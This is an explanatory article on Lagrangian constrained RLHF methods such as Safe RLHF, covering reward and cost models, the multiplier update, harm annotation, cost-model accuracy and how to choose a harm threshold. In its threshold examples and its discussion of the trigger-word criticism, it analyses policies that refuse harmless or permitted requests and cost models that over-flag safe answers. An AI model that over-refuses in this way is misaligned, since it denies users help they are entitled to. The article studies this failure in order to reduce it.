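# Lagrangian multiplier methods for training language models to be helpful and harmless

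## Background: a harm limit in place of a fixed harm penalty

Lagrangian multiplier methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness under a limit that the developer sets. Training uses two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and a multiplier, λ, that sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. The training procedure raises λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it once the model is back within the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a Peking University group, presents the best-known method of this kind. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting a language model to human preferences.

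### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it π(y|x). RLHF changes this distribution in three stages, described in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). In the first stage, the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of good responses to produce the reference model, π_ref.

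Next comes the reward model. The reference model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. Many such preference pairs train a second model, r(x, y), which gives any response a single score. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

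If two responses to the same prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every reward would not change these probabilities, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

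In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step. The objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL term, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. A response that training has made ten times more likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 its penalty is about 0.23 reward points. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) say the penalty is there to preserve the quality of the language and to discourage the policy from over-optimising a reward model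 that only approximates what people want.

### Why one score is not enough

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A declines and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a full, well-organised answer. An annotator judging only helpfulness should prefer B, and one judging only harmlessness should prefer A. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar example, in which a detailed, accurate answer to a request for a methamphetamine synthesis counts as both helpful and extremely harmful.

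If annotators give only one overall preference, each has to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the reward model learns a mix of their decisions. The developer also cannot simply minimise harm, because a policy that refuses every request does very well on harmlessness but is useless.

The obvious repair is to train two models. Alongside the reward model, the developer fits a cost model c(x, y) that scores how harmful a response is; in Safe RLHF a positive cost means harmful and a negative one safe. The simplest way to combine the two is a fixed weighting:

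maximise E[r(x, y) − ν·c(x, y)]

with the KL charge as before. Dai and colleagues call this reward shaping. The constant ν is the developer's to choose, and choosing it is harder than it looks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the objection in general terms: a designer has no way to convert a desired level of safety into the right trade-off weight before running the training. With too small a penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with too severe a penalty it may learn nothing. So the developer picks a weight, pays for a training run, measures the harm rate and tries again. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100.

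Ray and colleagues also object to a fixed weight because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A fixed weight keeps rewarding the policy for lowering the cost past that point. This matters a good deal for language models, because an easy way for a chatbot to lower the cost is to decline more requests.

### The limit and its multiplier

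The alternative is to state the acceptable amount of harm and leave the weight open:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning gives no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant d, which makes their threshold −d. They left the KL term out of the formal problem and added it in the implementation, whereas Chittepu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues include it in the objective. By August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treated the Safe RLHF formulation as "the standard constrained RLHF objective".

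τ is a number on the cost model's scale, not a permitted percentage of harmful responses. It limits harm only as well as the cost model measures it.

To solve the problem, one moves the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian is:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[c(x, y)] − τ), with λ ≥ 0

The policy is chosen to maximise L, and the multiplier λ to minimise it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be optimal. If a policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the original objective. The policy with the highest minimum L therefore solves the constrained problem.

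Chittepu et al. and Huang et al. also assume that some policy has an average cost strictly below τ. This assumption lets them swap the order of maximising and minimising, so that a search over λ leads to the right policy. If a developer sets τ lower than even constant refusal can achieve, no solution exists and λ climbs throughout training. Some implementations put a ceiling on λ, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* does.

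OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, came with an analogy that helps explain λ. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and the pay is high, reckless driving may be profitable. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it. The multiplier λ corresponds to the fine, since it determines how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost.

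When the average cost E[c] exceeds the limit τ, λ rises because harmful responses still earn more reward than they lose to the penalty at the current λ. The usual rule adds to λ a small multiple of the constraint violation, E[c] − τ, and resets any negative result to zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of update as standard. When average cost falls below τ, the violation becomes negative and the same rule lowers λ.

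If a policy trained on reward alone would already meet the harm limit, the limit does not bind and λ should be zero. A positive λ would make the policy give up helpfulness for a reduction in harm that the developer did not ask for. When the limit does bind, the correct λ is what economists call a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as one loosens the limit. With λ = 2, raising τ by 0.1 improves the objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty, by about 0.2 points. A high λ at convergence therefore means that the last small reduction in harm required a relatively large sacrifice in the objective.

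### The optimal policy for a given λ

For any fixed λ and any β above zero, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian has an exact form, which both Huang and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues derive:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β)

The factor π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives the response, so a response the reference model would never produce keeps zero probability whatever its score. The difference r − λc is the response's reward minus its harm penalty. The exponential turns this net score into a multiplying factor, and β sets how sharply the factor responds to the score. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the responses with the best net scores. The sign ∝ means that the products for each prompt must be rescaled to sum to one. Because of this rescaling, λ cancels out for any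 prompt whose responses all have the same cost.

In an invented example, the reference model answers a dangerous request half the time and declines it half the time. The answer has reward 2 and cost 3, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −2.

| λ | Chance of dangerous answer, β = 1 | Average cost, β = 1 | Chance of dangerous answer, β = 0.1 | Average cost, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.40 | over 99.9% | 3.00 |
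| 0.3 | 62% | 1.11 | 99.3% | 2.97 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 38% | −0.11 | 0.7% | −1.97 |
| 1 | 5% | −1.76 | under 0.1% | −2.00 |

Average cost falls as λ grows, and Chittepu and colleagues prove that under the optimal policy it can never rise. This justifies raising λ when there is too much harm. The table also shows why a good fixed weight is hard to guess. At β = 0.1, the policy goes from nearly always answering to nearly always declining between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, which a developer could not have predicted from the value of λ alone. With τ = 0 and β = 1, the policy just meets the limit at λ ≈ 0.48 even though it still gives the dangerous answer 40% of the time, because the refusals' negative costs offset the answers' positive ones.

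The formula also implies that, in theory, adapting the multiplier helps only by finding the right weight. Huang and colleagues note that an arbitrary fixed λ need not solve the constrained problem, but the optimal λ does. A developer who happened to set ν to that optimal value would therefore be aiming at the same policy. Dai and colleagues report that Safe RLHF did better than their fixed weights. If the theory holds, either the optimal weight fell between the ones they tried, or the difference came from how training proceeded, since PPO on a finite budget only approximates π_λ.

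### Origins in constrained reinforcement learning

The mathematics is older than language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions and limits the expected total of each. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach to such problems. Ray and colleagues later proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the common framework for safe exploration and combined PPO with a learned multiplier. Across 18 simulated robot environments, this PPO-Lagrangian cut constraint violations to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but it also cut task return to 24%. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that recalculates its penalty at every update, kept 78% of the return but left 59% of the violations.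 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated λ as a controller that holds cost at a set point and documented that it tends to overshoot and oscillate.

A program could count collisions in those environments, but harm in text has no such counter, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement listed learning rewards and costs from human preferences among the open problems. In July 2023 the Peking University group released preference data for this purpose as BeaverTails, which Ji and colleagues believed was the first dataset to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. It held about 362,000 comparisons for each, and they used a smaller release to train a reward model and a cost model and to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Safe RLHF, published that October by some of the same authors, applied three rounds of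 training to the same starting model. Dai and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first work to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the cost is assigned once, at the last token.

### What the practitioner has to decide

The constrained form removes one choice, the weight, and leaves several others. In the order in which they arise:

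1. What counts as harm, and how annotators should label it separately from helpfulness.
2. How to train the cost model, and what its zero point stands for. Rewards need no zero, but a threshold on cost does.
3. Where to set τ, and over which prompts to average. The same policy will have one average cost on hostile prompts and another on everyday ones.
4. Whether an average is strict enough, given that safe responses can offset harmful ones.
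5. Whether to adjust λ during training or compute it beforehand. Adjusting it means choosing a policy algorithm, a starting λ and a step size; computing it beforehand means training the policy once, with the weight held constant.
6. Which signals to watch while training runs, above all whether λ settles, swings or keeps climbing.
7. How to test the finished policy for harm with something other than the cost model that trained it, and how to check that it still answers legitimate requests.

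## Labelling harm and training the cost model

A cost model learns whatever its annotators treat as harmful, so the developer must first decide what to ask them. Dai and colleagues ask annotators to label each response as safe or unsafe, then to make two separate rankings of the responses to each prompt.

### Two-stage annotation

In the first stage an annotator reads a prompt together with one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm:

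- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotyping
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

The annotator marks the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Some categories are broad. "Controversial topics" covers discussion of divisive issues and political ideologies, so a developer who reuses these labels may train a cost model that penalises an even-handed answer about abortion law.

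The scheme comes from BeaverTails, where Ji and colleagues judge each question and response as a pair, by whether the response neutralises the risk in the question. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model replies that theft is illegal and can have serious consequences, the pair is safe. A filter that scored only the question would probably reject it.

In the second stage, the annotator sees several responses to one prompt, with their safety labels, and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each Safe RLHF prompt had three to six responses, which makes 3 to 15 pairs. Ji and colleagues require every safe response to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. This requirement matters because the cost model has to fit both the labels and the rankings. An annotator who thinks a label is wrong can flag it for the research team to correct.

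Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that annotators found it hard to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so they wrote two guides, one on the harm categories and one on how ranking for helpfulness differs from ranking for harmlessness. Their contractor tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they checked.

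To test whether separate rankings were worthwhile, the researchers also collected a single overall preference on the first-round responses. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers' approval rate for the overall preferences was below 80%.

Two people guessing would agree on half the pairs, so agreement is still low even with the questions separated. It was lower still in the larger BeaverTails release, which averaged 3.34 annotations per question-answer pair, at 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues got about the same agreement from a single preference. The data differ, so this does not refute their comparison, but separating the questions may improve agreement less at scale. Agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label was much higher, at 81.68%. Annotators seem to be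 more reliable on whether a response is harmful than on which of two responses is more harmful.

Ji and colleagues also trained a policy on combined preferences. GPT-4 judged it more harmless than the starting model in 68.64% of comparisons, compared with 82.57% for Safe RLHF. The two runs differed in their training objectives as well as their annotations, so the gap cannot be attributed to the annotations alone.

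### The loss, term by term

The cost model starts from the same pre-trained language model as the policy, LLaMA-7B. Dai and colleagues replace its final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Each training example contains a prompt x, a more harmful response y_w, a less harmful response y_l, and a sign for each response: s = +1 if the annotator labelled it harmful and s = −1 if safe. The subscript w stands for "win", and here the winner is the worse response. The loss on one pair is:

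−log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w·c(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l·c(x, y_l))

The first term is a ranking term, the same Bradley–Terry loss that trains the reward model, and it shrinks as the more harmful response's cost rises above the other's. The remaining two are sign terms, one per response. A sign term is small when the cost is far on the correct side of zero, and it grows roughly in proportion to the cost's distance from zero on the wrong side. When both responses in a pair are safe, or both are unsafe, the sign terms push their costs in the same direction and only the ranking term separates them. From the second round of training, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty, 0.01 times the squared cost, to keep the costs from growing too large.

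For the request about becoming a serial killer, the full answer is harmful and the refusal is safe. Suppose the cost model gives the answer a cost of 1.5 and the refusal a cost of −0.5. The table shows the loss on this pair, and what happens if the model adds 1 to both costs.

| Term | Costs 1.5 and −0.5 | Costs 2.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Sign, harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.08 |
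| Sign, safe refusal | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.18 |

The ranking term stays the same because the gap is still 2. The total rises because the refusal now has a positive cost, which contradicts its label.

### Why the threshold needs a zero

If the cost model were trained with the ranking term alone, its costs, like rewards, would be meaningful only when comparing responses to the same prompt. The average cost over many prompts would then be arbitrary, and so would any limit on it. A developer could set τ = 0, but that limit would be unrelated to what annotators consider harmful.

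Dai and colleagues explain the sign terms by imagining, for every prompt, a response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful amounts to ranking it as more harmful than y₀. The Bradley–Terry probability of that ranking is σ(c(x, y) − 0) = σ(c(x, y)), which is the expression in the sign term. Labelling a response safe amounts to the opposite ranking, with probability σ(−c(x, y)). Nobody has to write y₀, because its cost is zero by definition.

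A cost of 0 corresponds to an even chance that an annotator would call the response harmful, a cost of 1 to a 73% chance, and a cost of −3 to about 5%. These percentages are approximate because the ranking term also affects the scores. Dai and colleagues note that their method reduces to fixed weighting if the sign information is removed and the multiplier is no longer updated.

### How accurate the cost model was

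Each of the three rounds of Safe RLHF produced new responses, new labels and a new cost model. Dai and colleagues also trained a combined model on balanced data from all three rounds and used it only for evaluation.

| Test accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Gives a cost with the correct sign | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

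The cost models' ranking accuracy of 74–76% is not far below the limit set by noisy labels. If two annotators judge independently and agree on 66.53% of pairs, even a model that always picks the majority view will match a single annotator on at most about 79% of pairs.

Sign accuracy matters more for the constraint, and it dropped by about eleven points after the first round. One likely reason is that the task became harder. In the second round, the researchers began attacking the model with their own prompts, and the responses came from a policy that had already learned to avoid the most obvious harm. The first-round score of 95.62% may also have been too high. By the same arithmetic, the 81.68% label agreement in the larger BeaverTails release would limit sign accuracy to about 90%, so the first-round labels were probably either unusually consistent or split with some overlap between the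 training and test data. Each response appears in several pairs, so a random split of the pairs can put the same response in both sets, which splitting the data by prompt avoids.

### Using a safety classifier instead

An ordinary safety classifier also has a zero point and doesn't need rankings. Dai and colleagues tried using a classifier's logits, its raw scores before conversion to probabilities, as the cost, but the resulting policy improved much less on harmlessness than the one trained with the full cost model.

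Ji and colleagues ran a related experiment with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, and the same Lagrangian version of PPO. When the cost was the average of the 14 probabilities, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model on harmlessness in 59.07% of comparisons. Using the highest of the 14 probabilities raised this to 64.50%, well below the 82.57% with the ranking-based cost model. Ji and colleagues suggest that averaging does badly because the number of categories a response falls into is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

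Rankings probably help because they distinguish between responses that share a label. A vague hint about making a weapon and complete instructions for making one are both "unsafe", and a classifier trained on that label alone isn't trained to score them differently. A policy that moved from the instructions to the hint would therefore get little credit for it. But these experiments didn't test every possible classifier, and one trained on better labels might do well.

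### The trigger-word criticism

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model scores responses more on alarming words than on meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says it cannot be done without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. Human reviewers considered the response safe, but the cost model gave it 0.80, where a score above zero means harmful. A response that flatly refused to help someone get into government databases, calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical", scored 0.70. Advice on smuggling information past surveillance, which reviewers considered unsafe, scored 0.84, only slightly more than the lockpicking response.

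They attribute part of the problem to the loss. Five responses to a prompt produce ten pairs but only five safety labels. They argue that the rankings can therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero merely because another response is safer. In their example, the safer response's cost is fixed at −0.9, and the other's reaches 0.1 once there are about twice as many comparisons as labels.

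This argument relies on a miscount of the loss terms. The loss that Dai and colleagues give includes the sign terms for every pair, so the label of a response that appears in four comparisons counts four times. With that correction, the best cost for the less safe response in the example is half of −0.9, or −0.45, which is still safe. In a second calculation, Pandit and colleagues treat y_w as the safe response, the reverse of Safe RLHF's convention, and get a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the model scores correctly. With the roles corrected, the loss is about 0.44.

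Pandit and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from their test set, generated responses with the Safe RLHF policy and had people check the results. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 responses as safe, and reviewers agreed on 86 of them. The replacement cost model classified 786 as safe, and reviewers agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model must therefore have flagged at least 628 responses that reviewers considered safe.

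On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the same cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, only slightly better than the 53.4% it would get by labelling every response unsafe. This seems inconsistent with the 84–96% that Dai and colleagues report, and Pandit and colleagues do not explain the difference. A constant added to every score would produce this pattern, because it would push most safe responses above the zero threshold without changing the rankings. A mismatch in checkpoint or input format could cause such a shift.

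Another test used XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, Safe RLHF's cost model was right on 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones, while the replacement was right on 225 and 187. The score of 14 is odd because a model that flags nearly everything should do well on harmful prompts. It makes sense if the count covers refusals that the cost model recognised as safe. Otherwise, it suggests a fault in the test.

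The replacement doesn't use rankings. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, plus a new output layer, on 2,500 responses labelled harmful or harmless. The model outputs a probability. Their annotators wrote or checked many examples in which a harmless response contains sensitive terms, and they labelled a response unsafe if it could be used maliciously, whatever the user's stated purpose. The model made one mistake on a held-out set of 48 items. That set is tiny, but when they retrained the model on Safe RLHF's training data, it got 97% of the 1,000 test examples right.

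A better cost model also seems to produce a better policy. Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's Lagrangian training and changed only the cost model. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the share judged both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 64.5%. (Their full method also swaps the multiplier for a fixed penalty.)

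These results are good evidence that the tested cost model flagged far too much, but weaker evidence that trigger words were the reason. Testing this explanation would mean changing the alarming words while keeping the meaning the same, then checking whether the score changed. There is some reason to doubt it, because about 45% of the labelled pairs in BeaverTails are safe responses to hostile questions, so the training data already included many refusals with alarming words in them. The results also don't show that labels alone beat labels plus rankings, since the replacement started from a newer model that Meta had already tuned for safe conversation.

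### PKU-SafeRLHF and severity labels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to BeaverTails with 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, most of which were written by language models. It raises the number of harm categories to 19. People and AI systems labelled the data together, which the researchers say makes the labels more consistent. The dataset also has 166,800 preference comparisons, with both separate rankings and single overall preferences.

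The main novelty for cost modelling is a severity label on each unsafe pair. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person affected recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and requires a national or international response. Moderate cases make up 72.5% of the unsafe pairs, and the rest are split almost evenly between minor and severe.

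Severity is harder to predict than safety. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the data separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but it found only 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones. Their cost model does not use severity. Its labels are still +1 and −1, so the sign terms treat an insult and a terrorist plot alike. The printed cost loss contains only these sign terms, although the text describes it as a modified ranking loss. The version in Dai and colleagues has both ranking and sign terms.

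They checked the zero point against safety grades from human annotators, where grades of 3 or below counted as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. This suggests that this kind of training can put the zero in the right place, though the makers were checking their own cost model, which is different from the one Pandit and colleagues tested.

### Checks before training the policy

Ranking accuracy is the easiest check on the cost model. The developer should measure it on prompts the model has never seen and compare it with how often annotators agree with each other. A separate figure for pairs in which both responses are unsafe is also useful, because a model can score well overall just by telling refusals apart from harmful answers.

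A single accuracy figure for the cost model's error at zero doesn't show whether the model misses harm or raises false alarms, and the balance between the two changes as the policy improves. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are harmful, and the cost model gets the sign wrong for 14% of harmful responses and 14% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it will flag 43 harmful ones and 133 safe ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false. The developer should therefore collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses, group them by cost, and find the cost at which half are harmful. If that cost is 0.8, the zero is off by 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 from every cost fixes it without changing any ranking. If it isn't fixed, this constant bias shifts the limit on average cost by the same amount.

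The last check is whether trigger words cause the cost model to score harmless answers as harmful. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are a reasonable start. The developer should score both a direct, helpful answer and a refusal for each prompt, and both should have negative costs. It helps to add pairs that differ only in wording, such as instructions for "killing" and "stopping" a computer process, and some ordinary questions about cooking or travel. If answers to the ordinary questions also get positive costs, the cost model's zero point is probably in the wrong place. If only answers with alarming wording do, the cost model needs more harmless examples of that kind, or the policy may learn to refuse those questions.

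## Choosing the cost threshold

Dai and colleagues replaced a limit on the cost of every response with a limit on the average cost, using a threshold τ intended to control how often the policy gives harmful responses. They set τ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third.

Limiting the average cost only loosely controls how often the model gives harmful responses, because safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, if a fifth of the responses are harmful with a cost of +4 and the rest are safe with a cost of −5, the average is −3.2, which meets a limit of −3.

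The method and experiment sections of the paper give no reason for choosing −3. The most likely reason for going below 0 is that a limit of 0 was no longer binding. Alpaca-7B's responses were at first split almost evenly around a cost of 0, but the first round moved them clearly to the safe side, and the second round started from that safer policy. With τ still at 0, λ would probably have fallen, and the policy could have become more harmful without breaking the limit. Dai and colleagues say the model was safe enough by the third round that training mostly maintained its harmlessness. Even −3 may therefore no longer have been hard to meet.

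These runs don't show what the lower threshold achieved by itself, because between the first and second rounds the researchers also quadrupled the multiplier's step size, halved its starting value, added adversarial prompts and trained a new cost model with a penalty on large scores. That penalty pulls costs towards zero, so −3 was probably harder to reach than it would have been with the old cost model.

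### A worked example

To see the effect of different thresholds, suppose β = 1 and a policy has three possible responses to a dangerous request. One, the safe answer, gives the user something useful but leaves out the dangerous part.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.5 | 3 | +4 |
| Safe answer | 0.4 | 2 | −2 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | −5 |

The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β), which gives three weights:

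H = 0.5·exp(3 − 4λ)

S = 0.4·exp(2 + 2λ)

R = 0.1·exp(5λ)

Each response's probability is its weight divided by H + S + R, so the average cost is (4H − 2S − 5R)/(H + S + R). The right λ makes this average equal to τ.

For τ = −2, multiplying out gives 4H − 2S − 5R = −2H − 2S − 2R. The S terms cancel, leaving R = 2H, or 0.1·exp(5λ) = exp(3 − 4λ). Taking logarithms gives 9λ = 3 + ln 10, so λ ≈ 0.589. The weights H, S and R are then about 0.95, 9.60 and 1.90. Dividing by their total of 12.46 gives 7.6% harmful answers, 77.1% safe answers and 15.3% refusals.

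The same steps give 4H = 2S + 5R for τ = 0 and 7H + S = 2R for τ = −3. Neither equation has a tidy solution, but average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so a simple numerical search finds the right value.

| τ | λ | Harmful answers | Safe answers | Refusals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 76.7% | 22.6% | 0.8% | 2.75 |
| 0 | 0.289 | 35.7% | 59.5% | 4.8% | 2.26 |
| −2 | 0.589 | 7.6% | 77.1% | 15.3% | 1.77 |
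| −3 | 0.927 | 0.8% | 64.2% | 35.0% | 1.31 |
| −4 | 1.361 | under 0.1% | 33.2% | 66.7% | 0.67 |

Tightening the cost limit as far as τ = −2 mostly replaces harmful answers with safe ones. Below −2, the share of safe answers also declines. Going from −2 to −3 reduces harmful answers by 6.8 percentage points and safe ones by 12.9 points, with refusals replacing both.

The turning point comes at −2 because that is the cost of the safe answer. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives:

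d log π_λ(y|x)/dλ = (average cost for prompt x − c(x, y))/β

Raising λ makes a response more likely while its cost is below the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely once the average falls below the response's cost. A developer should therefore find out the typical cost of good, safe answers to dangerous prompts, because setting the threshold below that level starts to turn those answers into refusals.

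### Absolute scores, margins and rates

Theoretical work tends to take the threshold as given. For instance, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes its thresholds only as minimum performance requirements. In practice, the developer has to decide both what kind of quantity to limit and how much of it to allow.

Safe RLHF sets the threshold as an absolute score, as the example does. This is the most direct choice when the cost model has a reliable zero point, but the same score can mean something different each time the model is retrained.

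Huang and colleagues require the policy to be safer than the reference model by a margin b. In terms of cost, their constraint is:

E_π[c] ≤ E_ref[c] − b

In the worked example, the reference model has an average cost of 0.5·4 − 0.4·2 − 0.1·5 = 0.7, so τ = −2 is the same as a margin of 2.7 below that average. The two forms are equivalent for one fixed cost model, but they can give different results when the scores shift. If a retrained cost model adds 10 to all three costs, the responses keep the same order and spacing, but the lowest cost is now 5, so no policy can meet τ = −2. The reference model's average also rises by 10, so a margin of 2.7 still leads to the same policy.

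The shift can differ from prompt to prompt. If the cost model adds some amount f(x) to the cost of every response to prompt x, the average of f(x) appears on both sides of the constraint and cancels. Training on rankings alone leaves this kind of shift undetermined, so a margin works with a cost model that has no meaningful zero.

But a margin says nothing about how harmful the final policy is. If the reference model is very harmful, a policy can beat it comfortably and still be unfit for release. If the reference model already refuses most dangerous requests, the same margin may be impossible. Repeated rounds add a further complication, because each round's reference model is the previous round's policy, and a fixed margin demands a new improvement every time. Huang and colleagues tried eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4 with a cost model from Safe RLHF, and the trained policies came close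 to meeting them. (A negative margin allows the policy to be somewhat less safe than the reference model.)

The developer can also limit the rate of harmful responses. If a harmful response costs 1 and any other response costs 0, the average cost is the share of harmful responses, and τ = 0.05 allows 5% of them. This limit is much easier to explain to the people who have to approve a model. It also gives a refusal no advantage over a safe answer, which makes a large difference in the worked example:

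| Limit | Harmful answers | Safe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of −2 | 7.6% | 77.1% | 15.3% |
| Rate of 7.6% | 7.6% | 89.3% | 3.0% |
| Average score of −3 | 0.8% | 64.2% | 35.0% |
| Rate of 0.8% | 0.8% | 95.9% | 3.2% |

The rate limit produces far fewer refusals for the same amount of harm. However, it counts all harmful responses equally, and the earlier experiments with safety classifiers suggest that ignoring degrees of harm weakens training. Low rates are also hard to measure during a run. If 1% of responses are harmful, a batch of 128 has a 28% chance of containing none.

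Yes-or-no labels do not by themselves produce a rate limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes an algorithm in which several annotators judge whether each response is safe. The inverse of σ converts the share who say "unsafe" into a score, and the scores are then averaged over responses. The threshold therefore applies to an average score, so very safe responses can again offset harmful ones.

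Another possibility is to swap the two objectives. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score, which protects helpfulness directly. In an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF data with two candidate responses per prompt, the minimum was −0.6473 and the reference model scored −0.8867, a shortfall of 0.2394. Training reduced the shortfall to 0.0006, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Because learned helpfulness scores have no natural zero, the minimum is more informative as a margin of about 0.24 over the reference model than as an absolute score.

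### Stopping where a score stops tracking quality

A cost model only approximates human judgement, so pushing cost lower may eventually stop making responses safer. Similarly, optimising a learned reward too far can make the true quality worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a separate "gold-standard" model in place of human raters.

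This suggests setting the threshold at the point where the score stops being useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched a human reply. The other was 1 if the line had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

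To find the proxy points, they trained policies to maximise one reward at a time with no KL penalty, and plotted a separate evaluation score during training. The evaluation score rose, then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores to look for the best combination of rewards. This combination differed from the two separate peaks and worked better as a pair of thresholds. In the main experiments, the thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Each intent score is 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.48 means that 48% of replies should have the right intent.

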